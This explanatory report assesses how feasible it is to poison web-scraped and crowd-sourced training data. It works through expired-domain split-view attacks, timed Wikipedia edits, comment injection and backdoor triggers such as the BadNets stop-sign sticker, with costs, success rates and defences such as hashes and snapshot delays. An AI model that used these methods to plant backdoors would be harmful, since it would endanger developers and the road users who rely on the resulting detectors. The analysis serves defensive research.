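# How feasible it is to poison large scraped and crowd-sourced training datasets

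## How training data reaches a model and how it can be poisoned

Data poisoning means deliberately altering training data so that a model trained on it misbehaves as the attacker intends. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first known case to 2006, when the target was software that generated signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. Both kinds of system learned from material that strangers sent them. Developers of large image and language models are now in a similar position, because they gather training data from the open web, customers' cars and contractors.

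Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) observed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that a very large body of research assumes the attacker can already modify the dataset, and then studies the harm. The feasibility of poisoning depends just as much on how an outsider would get altered samples into the dataset and how many samples the attack needs.

### A detector for roads and pavements

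A detector for a car or a delivery robot, for example, receives camera images and point clouds from a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing laser pulses. It outputs boxes around pedestrians, vehicles and traffic signs, each with a class name. Its developers start with an encoder that has already been trained on a very large collection of web images. The encoder is a network that turns an image into numbers that later layers use. The developers then fine-tune it, continuing its training on vehicle recordings in which people have drawn and named the boxes.

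This is still the usual approach in 2026. *Geometry-Grounded Unified 3D Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most camera-based driving systems build on general-purpose image networks, which were trained by classifying images, by self-supervision (training without labels) or by matching images to text. The paper's own system starts instead from a network for reconstructing 3D scenes, but that network also contains DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder.

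The LiDAR half has a weaker link to web data. *ALOOD* (2026), a paper on recognising unfamiliar objects in LiDAR data, describes an earlier system that aligned a LiDAR encoder's features with those of CLIP, an encoder trained on large numbers of image-text pairs. The paper also calls vision-language models underexplored in LiDAR perception, so LiDAR encoders shaped by web data are possible but not yet the norm.

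The detector therefore depends on a huge dataset that nobody has looked through and a smaller one that people have labelled.

### Four routes into the data

Web image datasets are too large and too legally awkward to distribute as files, so the maintainer publishes a list that pairs web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images from those addresses. LAION-5B, one of the largest, has five billion entries. The list stays fixed, but the content and ownership of an address can change. Split-view poisoning means changing what a listed address serves after the list is published, and Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders could do this to widely used datasets. The attacker can choose the new image but cannot change its caption or add or remove entries.

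Other datasets are built from website snapshots, which Wikipedia and Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, publish at regular intervals. Developers train on these snapshots instead of the live pages. Wikipedia's editors revert most vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot taken during those minutes keeps the bad edit permanently. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker edits a page just before a scheduled snapshot. The attacker can change anything on the page, including the text, but only for a very short time. This method matters less for the detector than the address lists do, because Wikipedia snapshots are mostly used to train language models. However, some of the image lists also index pictures from Wikipedia articles.

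The fine-tuning data come from vehicles. BMW's *Data protection notice on the collection of video data* describes a programme for customers' cars that starts in Germany on 1 April 2026 and then extends across the European Economic Area. A car keeps a recording, of at most 120 seconds, only if the driver has consented and a qualifying event occurs, such as an emergency-brake warning or an obstacle on the road. Volkswagen Group lists similar events (emergency braking, full manual braking, a sudden swerve) and transmits the sensors' own detection results along with the camera images. Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice* also requires the owner's consent to share recordings for "fleet learning", and its *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice* gives lane lines and street signs as examples of what is learned from such recordings.

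An outsider cannot alter these files directly, but anyone can change what the cars record by putting an object beside a road. According to the BMW notice, the company uses GPS position to avoid duplicate recordings of the same place, which should limit how often one altered street corner enters the data. But it also deletes the vehicle identification number soon after upload to protect privacy, and after that nobody can trace a suspicious clip to the car that recorded it. BMW may also pass recordings on to component makers and development partners, so a bad clip could reach other companies.

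Recordings are of little use for training a detector until someone labels them. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, interviewed 20 specialists from six companies and four research institutes in Europe between October 2024 and April 2025. In the car industry, annotated data pass between carmakers, their direct suppliers and those suppliers' own suppliers, each with its own tools and quality checks. The interviews revealed 18 recurring types of error, including wrong class names, faulty bounding boxes, and limited review and logging. One quality expert complained that annotation teams get no feedback, so mistakes recur. The study covered honest mistakes and did not look for sabotage, but a deliberately false label would resemble these errors, and limited logging would make it hard to trace who added it.

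What an attacker can control on each route:

| Route | Image | Caption | Label or box | Physical scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published list of web addresses | Yes | No | No | No |
| Periodic snapshot of a site | Yes, briefly | Yes, briefly | No | No |
| Fleet recordings | Only through the scene | No | No | Yes |
| Hired annotators | No | No | Yes | No |

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) places data poisoning among the attacks that generally require privileged access to a data or model pipeline, which would rule out most outsiders. That seems right for labels, since the attacker has to work for an annotation supplier or break into one. It is much less clear for the other routes, where the attacker alters a web page or a street and the developer then collects the altered data. The disagreement arises partly because the survey's pipeline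 begins at the vehicle's sensors, which leaves out the web images used to train the encoder.

### What the attacker wants

The crudest poisoning attacks try to make the model worse at everything. NIST calls this availability poisoning and notes that simple versions, such as flipping labels, may require poisoning a large percentage of the data. It is also the easiest kind to notice, because the usual performance figures drop. For example, a developer's own tests should reveal that a detector misses pedestrians everywhere.

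Targeted poisoning changes a model's output only on a small number of inputs that the attacker picked in advance, such as one particular sign at one junction. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger, such as a pattern, an object or a phrase, appears in the input, and then it does what the attacker trained it to do. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the data the finished model receives. On a road, an attacker may need only a sticker to meet the second requirement.

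In Gupta and Passerone's formalisation, an attacker turns a training set D into D′ = D ∪ Δ, where Δ contains at most ε injected, altered or mislabelled samples. The attacker tries to maximise the model's error, either on all inputs or on a chosen subset, while keeping D′ close enough to D to pass data-validation checks. Raising the error on all inputs typically requires broad access to the data, but a few well-chosen samples can be enough to raise it on a subset.

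Attacks also differ in whether the labels are correct. In a dirty-label attack, the label or bounding box is false. For example, a stop sign with a sticker on it is labelled "speed limit". In a clean-label attack, every label is correct and the attacker alters only the image, the point cloud or the scene. NIST notes that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples but assume a more realistic attacker. An attacker who can only influence fleet recordings is mostly limited to clean-label attacks, because the carmaker's annotators will label what they see.

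Datasets distributed as lists of web addresses do not fit neatly into the division between clean-label and dirty-label poisoning. NIST defines clean-label poisoning as an attack in which the attacker does not control the labels. Replacing a picture on the web meets this definition, because the attacker cannot change the picture's caption in the dataset. But the old caption may not describe the new picture. Whether the label is accurate is the more useful test for predicting what a model will learn, and by that test a swap that makes the caption wrong is a dirty-label attack.

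### The stop sign with a sticker

The standard historical example is a traffic-sign experiment in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which NIST credits as the first backdoor poisoning attack. The researchers used Faster R-CNN, a leading object detector of the time, and 8,612 images of US roads with boxes around stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They copied some of the training images and pasted a picture of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, about the size of a Post-it note, at the bottom of the sign. They relabelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs and trained a separate network for each picture.

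The networks classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs, 94.2% of those with the bomb and 93.7% of those with the flower. On unaltered images, their average accuracy was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% respectively, compared with 90.0% for a network trained on clean data. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This suggested that a network could learn a trigger from digitally altered images and respond to a physical version, though one photograph is much weaker evidence than a road trial.

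They also tested whether the backdoor survives when a user downloads the American model and retrains its last layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% when the trigger was present. A network with no backdoor, retrained the same way, fell only from 72.7% to 70.2% when the trigger was present. The backdoor therefore survived in a weaker form, which is directly relevant to a detector whose developers start from someone else's encoder. The test favored the attacker in one respect, because the user left the inherited image-processing layers unchanged. Developers who fine-tune the whole encoder on driving data, as Xu and colleagues do, may erase more of the backdoor.

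The attacker in *BadNets*, however, is a dishonest contractor who runs the training and can change its settings at will. In their test on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues presented success with backdoored images at "only 10%" of the training set as a sign that the attack needed little poisoned data, but few outsiders could supply a tenth of someone else's dataset.

### Why an accuracy test misses a backdoor

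Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, which is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, and by clean accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. For the yellow square, the attack success rate was 90.3% and clean accuracy was 89.3%.

A developer's ordinary test measures only clean accuracy. The test images are held out from normal data, and none of them shows a stop sign with that sticker, so the test never activates the backdoor. If the developer takes the test set from the same poisoned collection, any triggered images in it carry the attacker's labels, and the test counts the backdoor's outputs as correct. Results for individual classes might raise some suspicion, because the network with the bomb trigger recognised 76.3% of clean speed-limit signs, compared with 88.3% for the network without a backdoor,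 a gap that the average mostly hides. But a detector can be weak on one class for many reasons unrelated to poisoning.

Attack success rates can also overstate the effect of poisoning, because a sticker on a sign causes some errors even in a network that hasn't been poisoned. In *BadNets*, the yellow square lowered such a network's average accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%.

Attacks on object detectors are harder to measure because one image contains many objects. Researchers usually report clean performance as mean average precision (mAP), a score that rewards finding objects and penalises false detections, but they measure attack success in different ways. *AnywhereDoor* (2025) measures the share of manipulated bounding boxes that behave as the attacker intended. *CIS-BA* (2025) uses the share of video frames in which a person goes undetected or is misclassified, and also reports a false trigger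 rate for frames where the attack activates without its trigger. Their success rates are therefore not comparable.

A high success rate can also mislead. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, point out that a detector may draw two boxes around the same object, one with the attacker's class and one with the true class, and that this is usually counted as a success. When they re-ran an older misclassification attack on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, the attack had a 99.45% success rate on one detector, but the detector still found the true class for 75.94% of the triggered objects. A car whose detector reports both "stop sign" and "speed limit" may well stop. For attacks meant to make an object vanish, some earlier papers used a fall in mean average precision (mAP) as evidence of success. Dunnett and colleagues reject this because duplicate or misplaced boxes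 also lower mAP.

### Counts and rates

The size of an attack can be measured by the poison count, which is the number of poisoned samples, or by the poisoning rate, which is their share of the training set. For example, 250 poisoned samples would be 2.9% of a set of 8,612 images, the size that Gu and colleagues used, but 0.025% of one million samples and 0.00025% of one hundred million.

The same poisoning rate can require very different amounts of work, depending on the size of the dataset. In one experiment, Carlini and colleagues poisoned 1,000 images in a dataset of about 400 million, a rate of 0.00025%. At that rate, an attacker would have to place 250 images in a dataset of 100 million.

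The feasibility of poisoning a large dataset depends heavily on whether success is determined by the proportion of poisoned samples or by their number. If the proportion matters, larger datasets are harder to poison. An attacker who needs 0.025% must place 250 samples in a set of one million and 25,000 in a set of one hundred million. If the number matters, a larger dataset offers no such protection, and experiments on language models have found that small numbers can suffice. The detector is exposed through both its large and small training sets. Its encoder learned from so many web images that any realistic number of poisoned ones would be a minute share, so an attack there would depend on the number being what matters. In its much smaller fine-tuning set, a few hundred bad samples could be a sizeable share, if the attacker can get them in.

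## Measurements of scraped datasets: expired domains and snapshot timing

Carlini and colleagues measured how easily an outsider can get bad samples into a large dataset. They studied ten image datasets that exist as lists of web addresses, and the public edit history of Wikipedia. They replaced no images and made no edits, so their results are estimates of how many listed images a stranger could have bought control of and how often a well-timed edit would have stayed up long enough to enter a snapshot.

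### How a lapsed domain gives control of listed images

A website's operator rents its domain name, and if the operator stops renewing it, the name lapses and anyone can register it. Suppose a driving school's website hosted forty photographs of road signs when a dataset's maintainer listed their addresses, and the school later closed and let its name lapse. Whoever registers the name next controls what those addresses return, so a developer who then downloads the dataset receives the new owner's pictures paired with the school's old captions. The new owner does not need to know when anyone will download the dataset, because every download after the purchase fetches the replacements.

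Criminals have already taken over expired domains to spread malware or steal data, including domains that once belonged to banks and domains from which other websites still loaded JavaScript. Carlini and colleagues therefore assume an attacker with little skill and little money.

The main restriction is that the attacker cannot change the captions. An attacker can look for the cheapest domains that host many listed images, or for domains whose images have captions that suit a particular aim. Someone who wants a model to misread stop signs needs captions that mention stop signs, for images on domains that are for sale. The shares that Carlini and colleagues report cover images with any caption, so they overstate what is available for one chosen target. Their training test has the same problem, because they picked ten target classes that already appeared in several captions of images they could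 have controlled, and an attacker with a fixed target cannot choose this way.

### What $1,000 would have bought

The researchers looked up every domain in each dataset in May 2022 and again in August 2022, each time from two data centres in different regions. They called a domain expired only if all four lookups returned a response that the name did not exist, which rules out most temporary faults. They called an expired domain buyable if at least one registrar offered it for sale in August 2022. They did not count names that speculators had already bought for resale, because buying those is often slow and expensive.

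They then took July 2023 prices from Google Domains, ranked the domains by listed images per dollar, and added up the images until the domains' total price reached a hypothetical budget of $1,000. They requested prices for only the top 10,000 domains in each dataset, so the results are lower bounds.

| Dataset | Released | Entries (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) | Approximate count |
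|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 4,400 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M) | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 200,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 750,000 |
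| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 230,000 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | 450,000 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | 250,000 |
| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 375 | 0.14% | 0.01% | 38,000 |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 | 0.24% | 0.02% | 55,000 |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | 0.01% | 35,000 |

The first three datasets pair faces with names, and most of the rest pair images with captions. The three large LAION datasets from 2022 together make up LAION-5B. The last three rows cover datasets released after the first version of the paper. Each count in the last column is the share multiplied by the size of the dataset.

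The paper is inconsistent about these shares. For the ten original datasets, the range is 0.02% to 0.79% in the running text, but at least 0.01% to at least 0.61% in the table of datasets. The figures above come from the table, where they are labeled as 2023 values.

Older datasets tend to have a larger share of their data exposed, because more of their domains have had time to expire. But when an attack depends on the number of samples the attacker controls, the huge recent datasets offer far more of them for the same money. An attacker could have bought nearly three times as large a share of PubFig as of Conceptual 12M, but that share of PubFig was fewer than 200 pictures. In LAION-400M, a share of 0.05% is about 200,000 images.

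The paper's best-known figure is that, for $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 41,000 images, or 0.01% of COYO-700M, about 75,000. The price is annual because the attacker has to keep the domains until the victim downloads the data. In LAION-400M, $1,000 is about seventeen times as much money as $60 but buys only about five times as many images, because the attacker would buy the cheapest domains first. The paper's training test used only 1,000 poisoned images, about a fortieth of what $60 would have bought, so money was clearly not the obstacle in 2023, though finding domains with the right captions may have been.

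Domains can expire before a dataset is released, so even developers who download it immediately can be exposed to poisoning. COYO-700M was released on 30 August 2022, after its maintainers had spent nearly a year collecting the data, and some of the earliest domains had already lapsed. Carlini and colleagues measured the dataset that same day and found that 0.1% of the images, roughly 750,000, were on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000.

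Nobody appears to have published a repeat of this count, so the latest figures are from 2022 and 2023. The share of each list on expired domains has probably grown since then. It is harder to guess how much of that share an outsider could still buy cheaply, because speculators also buy expired domains.

### Who was still downloading the images

Split-view poisoning affects only people who download the data after the attacker has bought the domains, so it would be harmless if everyone reused old copies. To find out whether people still download the datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each of the ten datasets: the three that hosted the most listed images, and three chosen at random from those for sale. They logged every request to these domains for twelve months, starting in August 2022, and their server answered each image request with a "not found" error.

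About 15 million requests arrived each month, many of them from search engines and other crawlers that were not downloading the datasets. To exclude these, the researchers applied two tests to each internet address. The address had to fetch at least 90% of the dataset's images listed on their six domains, including at least one from each domain, and at least half of its requests to those domains had to be for that dataset. For CC3M, the tests cut about 2,400 addresses a month to a few dozen. A general crawler would be very unlikely to pass, since the six domains had nothing in common except the dataset. Many of the remaining addresses also requested the images in the same order as the published list. That order is random, so the only explanation for the match is that they were working from the list.

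The paper reports that an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months, although the server ran for twelve. CC3M had at least 29 downloads a month and LAION-400M at least 10, while the three parts of LAION-5B had between 2 and 7 each. The method assumes that each user downloads from a single internet address. A large company would probably spread a download over many machines, so the count may well miss the users whose models matter most.

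Another explanation for the low figures for LAION-5B is that people rarely download it whole and instead use smaller lists drawn from it, such as LAION-Aesthetics. These lists contain the same image addresses, so someone who buys a domain to poison LAION-5B also poisons any list that includes images from that domain.

The maker of a road-scene detector usually starts from a finished encoder and never downloads the web images, so their exposure depends on when the encoder's maker downloaded them. An encoder trained on images fetched in 2021 is unaffected by a domain that changed hands in 2022. The researchers also searched two of the datasets for signs that such an attack had already happened and found none.

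### Checking each image against a hash

As a defence, Carlini and colleagues recommend that the maintainer compute a cryptographic hash of each image when first collecting it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if any part of the file changes. The maintainer publishes it in the list beside the image's address and caption. The downloading software then computes the hash of whatever it receives and discards the image if the two hashes differ. With a sound hash function such as SHA-256, an attacker has no practical way to make a different picture that passes.

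In 2022, only two of the datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, came with hashes of their images, and these gave users little protection. Neither dataset had an official download tool. The researchers examined the six most popular unofficial scripts for each and found only one per dataset that could check the hashes.

After the researchers warned the maintainers, six datasets began to publish SHA-256 hashes: CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added optional hash checking to img2dataset, the download tool behind about three-quarters of the requests that reached their domains. This was a large improvement for little effort, but the check protects only those who turn it on. The three datasets from 2023 were released without hashes, even though the paper was already public.

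Dataset users also have a good reason to leave the hash check off, because websites constantly resize, crop and re-encode their pictures, which changes the hash just as an attack would. Carlini and colleagues compared the original CC3M images from 2018 with a fresh download in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Enforcing the check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of those still online, nearly all of them presumably harmless.

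A perceptual hash avoids most of this waste because it stays roughly the same when an image is resized or compressed. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes. However, researchers have shown that an attacker can alter a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so the method is better at detecting accidental changes than deliberate attacks. Developers therefore have to choose between a reliable check and keeping the dataset at its full size, and those who aren't particularly worried about poisoning will probably keep the data.

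### LAION's lists since 2023

The non-profit LAION withdrew its LAION-5B dataset on 19 December 2023 because a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory had found links in it to suspected images of child sexual abuse, not because of poisoning. On 30 August 2024 it announced a replacement, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion entries. LAION (2024) reported that it had removed 2,236 links to suspected abuse images, using lists of known material from child-protection organisations. In mid-2026, LAION still presented Re-LAION-5B as its main image-text collection.

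Re-LAION-5B is still a list of addresses, all of them from the 2022 list. Users must now state their affiliation and agree to conditions before downloading it. This might discourage casual misuse, but it does little against split-view poisoning, because anyone who kept a copy of the 2022 list already knows the addresses.

The hashes make a bigger difference. LAION computed them in early 2023 in response to the work of Carlini and colleagues, and later used them to find the illegal images without opening them. According to LAION, the hashes ensure that no unknown image can enter a training set assembled from the links, but this is true only for users whose software checks the downloaded images against the hashes.

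The LAION-5B hashes were computed in early 2023, months or years after the images were collected from web crawls that ran up to September 2022. If an attacker bought a domain and replaced its images in between, the hashes would match the replacements. A domain that was lapsed and unclaimed in early 2023 had no image to hash, so a later buyer should have no hash to match. The hashes therefore protect against domain purchases made after early 2023 but not against earlier ones. Carlini and colleagues found no sign of an attack on LAION-400M up to August 2022, so this gap gives little reason for alarm.

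Carlini and colleagues describe the hashes as SHA-256, while LAION's announcement refers to MD5, an older function for which researchers can construct two different files with the same hash. This weakness would help an attacker who had prepared both files in advance and supplied one as the original photograph, but it is of little use to someone who has to match a stranger's photograph.

### Timing an edit to a Wikipedia snapshot

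An attacker who edits a Wikipedia page controls it for minutes rather than years, so they must know when the monthly snapshot will copy it. Wikipedia forbids developers from crawling its live pages, so an edit captured in the snapshot reaches everyone who uses that month's copy.

In 2022, English Wikipedia produced a snapshot on the 1st and the 20th of each month. Several programs ran in parallel, each copying its own block of articles in order of ID number, and the process took nearly a day. Only the starting time was public, but Carlini and colleagues showed that the edit logs could be used to work out when any particular article was copied.

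Every Wikipedia edit has a public timestamp, so each article in an old snapshot must have been copied between the last edit it includes and the first edit it lacks. This interval can be several days long for an article that people seldom edit, but the articles were copied in order, so edits to neighbouring articles can narrow it. For example, if the preceding article includes an edit from 14:05 and the following article lacks an edit from 14:40, the article between them was copied between those times. By combining the intervals in this way and fitting a straight line through them, the researchers estimated each copying time to within 27 minutes on average.

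Each program worked at nearly the same pace from one snapshot to the next. The predicted time for article *i* is therefore the start of the new snapshot plus the delay observed in the old one:

t_i ≈ t_0 + (t_i,prev − t_0,prev)

Here t_0 and t_0,prev are the start times of the new and previous snapshots, and t_i,prev is the estimated time at which the article was copied into the previous snapshot. Most of these predictions were correct to within about 30 minutes. Allowing for both sources of error, an attacker could expect to predict the true copying time to within roughly an hour.

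An hour is a long time on Wikipedia. The researchers collected every edit from January 2021 to June 2022 and identified reversions from the standard phrases that editors leave in their comments. Editors undid about half of the bad edits within five minutes, but about 32% of reversions took more than an hour. The attacker thus faces a trade-off. An edit made too late misses the snapshot altogether, and an edit made too early gives editors time to remove it. Let *a* be the adjustment, earlier or later, that the attacker makes to every predicted time. The expected share of successful edits is then

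A(a) = average over all articles of (1 − probability of reversion before copying) × (1 if the edit precedes copying, otherwise 0)

Carlini and colleagues computed this cautiously, using the latest possible copying time for the first factor and the earliest for the second, so that the uncertainty counted against the attacker both times. With the best value of *a*, the result was 6.5%.

The 6.5% figure is better understood as the chance that a single edit, timed in this way, ends up in the snapshot. At that rate, about one in fifteen, 250 poisoned articles would take some 3,800 edits, which is a lot of vandalism for one day but not an absurd amount for someone with many accounts. The paper presents the figure as the share of English Wikipedia that an attacker could poison. To reach that share, an attacker would have had to edit all of the roughly 6.5 million articles it had in 2022 within a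 day, and Wikipedia's limits on the rate of editing and its bans on abusive addresses would have stopped that very early. The paper acknowledges that these measures would probably prevent anyone from reaching 6.5%.

The researchers chose the best value of *a* after seeing the data, so the estimate slightly overstates the attacker's success. They also assumed only one attempt per article, whereas a real attacker could do better by repeating an edit after each reversion or choosing articles that few people watch. The researchers did not test the prediction with actual edits because they considered that unethical.

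Carlini and colleagues repeated the analysis for Wikipedias in 35 other languages and found 22 of them easier to poison than the English one. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, so an attacker can predict the timing more accurately. The lowest estimates may be misleading, because languages with few edits, such as Slovak and Slovenian, have wide intervals, for which the cautious method gives a very low bound. The warning about bans and rate limits also applies to these estimates. Language models for smaller languages tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia, which makes the exposure more serious.

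### Random order and a one-day hold

Frontrunning poisoning depends on predictable snapshot timing and on there being no delay between copying and publication. Carlini and colleagues proposed a remedy for each.

Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order, so that an attacker would have to keep a bad edit in place for the whole run to be sure it was copied. Editors of English Wikipedia took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism. If the copying were spread evenly over 24 hours, only about a tenth of the articles edited at the start would be copied before the edits were reverted. The researchers estimate that random ordering would protect 89.5% of articles, assuming that the attacker cannot keep restoring the edits from new accounts.

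The other proposal is for Wikipedia to copy the articles, wait a day, and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime before releasing the snapshot. Based on the 2021–2022 figures, extending the review time from five minutes to one day would raise the share of bad edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as many in the snapshot. This seems the better proposal because it works even if the attacker knows the timetable exactly. The delay would also do little harm, since training sets seldom need text less than a day old.

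Neither measure helps against an edit that nobody recognises as harmful. If an attacker writes a plausible sentence that affects only models trained on it, human editors may leave it in place indefinitely, so the attacker does not need to time the edit to a snapshot.

A one-day hold may also be too short for some projects. In May 2026, a Wikimedia developer counted reversions that restored a page to exactly an earlier version, across all Wikimedia projects and all years (xcollazo, 2026, *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*). Only 55% came within 48 hours, and 13% took more than a year. These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones for English Wikipedia because they include dictionaries, which dominate the list of projects with the slowest reversions, and cover all kinds of edits, not only vandalism. But they suggest that a waiting time chosen for English Wikipedia may not suit every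 other wiki.

### How Wikipedia's snapshots have changed

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has since rebuilt much of its snapshot system. On 12 January 2026 it decided to publish a new set of exports alongside the old ones and to produce both only once a month (Wikimedia 2026, public task tracker). The run due on 20 January never started, and the monthly schedule gives an attacker twelve opportunities a year instead of twenty-four. By August 2026 Wikimedia's download page directed users to the new exports and described the old text snapshots as deprecated.

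The new exports are made from stored tables, not by reading the live articles one after another. Wikimedia's *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps* describes a job that runs on the 1st of the month and writes out the tables' contents. Edits reach the tables through a live stream, typically about an hour late, and regular checks look for missing ones, according to Wikimedia's *[Dumps 2] Reconciliation mechanism to detect and fetch missing/mismatched revisions*. Wikimedia's *Implement an Airflow job that runs and publishes the XML dumps* reports an early test in 2024 in which the job used a single cut-off date for the whole wiki.

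If the finished system works in the same way, every page would have the same cut-off, and an attacker would no longer need to estimate when each article will be copied. This would remove much of the uncertainty that held the success rate down to 6.5%. But the attacker would have to make all the edits within the same short period, so bans and rate limits would have more effect. The new design might well make it easier to poison a handful of chosen articles, though it probably makes it harder to poison thousands.

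The developers' stated aims were simpler code and more reliable exports, and the changes were not a response to frontrunning poisoning. Their descriptions of the new system include neither a random order nor a waiting period for corrections. They did add SHA-256 hashes for the exported files, as Wikimedia's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* explains. These let a user confirm that a file arrived intact, but they don't protect against a bad edit that was already in the article when the export was made, because the hash is computed from the file with that edit in it.

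Part of the old system also remains. In the same discussion of the January decision, a developer confirmed that Wikimedia had no plan to remove the old job that exports current articles, which some users still preferred because the new system had no equivalent file. That job has also moved to new infrastructure since 2022, so the timing patterns that Carlini and colleagues measured may no longer hold for it and would need to be measured again.

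### Why Common Crawl is harder to protect

Both kinds of defence rely on a version of the data that somebody has reason to trust. For an image list, this is the picture the maintainer saw on the day of collection, and for Wikipedia it is the article after editors have had time to correct it. Common Crawl has no such version, because for most pages the crawler's copy is the first and only record that anyone makes for this purpose. A hash would prove that the copy had not changed since the crawl, but not whether the page already contained poisoned content when the crawler copied it.

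Comparing successive copies of a web page does not reliably reveal poisoning, because pages legitimately change from month to month, sometimes completely, and no amount of change is suspicious in itself. Nobody reviews these changes as Wikipedia's editors review edits to articles. A waiting period would not help either, because the owner of a site can leave the poisoned content up for as long as necessary. Carlini and colleagues concluded that any decision about which domains to trust would be ad hoc.

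This weakness also affects the image lists, because LAION's maintainers built theirs from Common Crawl. An attacker who placed a bad image on a page before the crawl would have avoided every check described so far, since the maintainers would have recorded the address and the later hash would have matched. The attacker would also have written the caption, which the maintainers took automatically from the page's code, and so would have avoided the main restriction on split-view poisoning. However, the attacker can't know in advance which pages the crawler will visit or which images will pass the maintainers' filters, whereas the buyer of a lapsed domain can read the list first.

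Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers could accept an image and its caption only if the same pair appears on many separate websites, so that an attacker would have to control many sites instead of one. They leave the details to future work. A strict rule would probably remove much of the everyday imagery that makes web data useful for recognising roads, signs and pedestrians, because an ordinary snapshot of a street corner usually appears on only one site, while a famous painting or a product photograph may appear on hundreds.

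## Known cases of tampered training data

Carlini and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had poisoned a web-scale dataset in a real attack. Since then, several groups have openly tried to corrupt what AI models learn. Some of their material has reached a public web archive, and one page has appeared in a released training set. As of December 2026, however, no deliberate attack on a scraped dataset has been confirmed to have changed a finished model.

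### A search for domains that changed hands

If someone bought a lapsed domain to poison a dataset, the domain should have a new owner and its images should differ from the ones the maintainer collected. Carlini and colleagues looked for domains with both signs, using public registration records to find when each was last bought.

They started with CC3M because they had its original images. Among the domains that hosted more than ten of those images, only one showed both traces. It belonged to a domain squatter, someone who buys lapsed names for profit, and it returned an advertisement for every image request. An exact comparison of the files turned up two more candidates, but in both cases the original owner had only let the registration lapse temporarily and the site had re-encoded its images.

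The squatter presumably wanted advertising revenue and had probably never heard of CC3M, so this was not data poisoning. But anyone who downloaded CC3M after that purchase received the advertisements, which shows that buying a domain can change what a dataset's users download.

LAION-400M was harder to check because nobody had kept the original images. The researchers had only each image's CLIP embedding from 2021, which they compared with their own downloads from April and August 2022. By August, 183 million images had changed noticeably, on 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains. The researchers inspected a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious.

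The search could have missed a good deal. A few thousand domains is only about one in a thousand of those with changed images, and an attacker who picked domains for their captions might well have bought small ones. A small trigger added to an otherwise unchanged photograph might not have altered CLIP's numbers enough to count as a change. An attacker who broke into a website instead of buying its domain would not have changed its ownership. The search covered only two datasets and ended in August 2022. It is decent evidence against a large, crude attack on them before that date, but weak evidence against a small, careful one.

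An attacker can also add text to a website without owning it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated an attacker who automatically posts comments on web pages. Of 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl snapshot, 3.4% had comment sections. In the simulation, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers typically apply. Multiplied together, these figures give a 0.13% chance of success on a randomly chosen page, so getting 250 poisoned pages into a training set would take about 190,000 attempts. If the attacker tried only pages with comment sections, about 6,300 attempts would be enough, before allowing for moderators and spam filters. This was a demonstration rather than a known case of tampering, because the researchers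 posted nothing on live sites.

### Nightshade and other image tools

Artists have kept up the longest known campaign to tamper with training data. Nightshade, a free tool released in January 2024, slightly alters a picture so that a text-to-image model trained on it learns something false about what the picture shows. A companion tool, Glaze, is meant to stop models from copying an artist's style. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of online opposition to AI, cites press coverage for the figure of 250,000 Nightshade downloads in the first five days.

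That figure is the number of copies of the software. There seems to be no count of how many altered pictures people then put online, or how many of those entered a training set. Zhang and colleagues traced the output of text and code tools but not image tools, which would have needed separate tests. This gap is unfortunate because the posts they collected from 25 Reddit communities mention the image tool Nightshade 465 times and the best-known text-poisoning service only 64 times.

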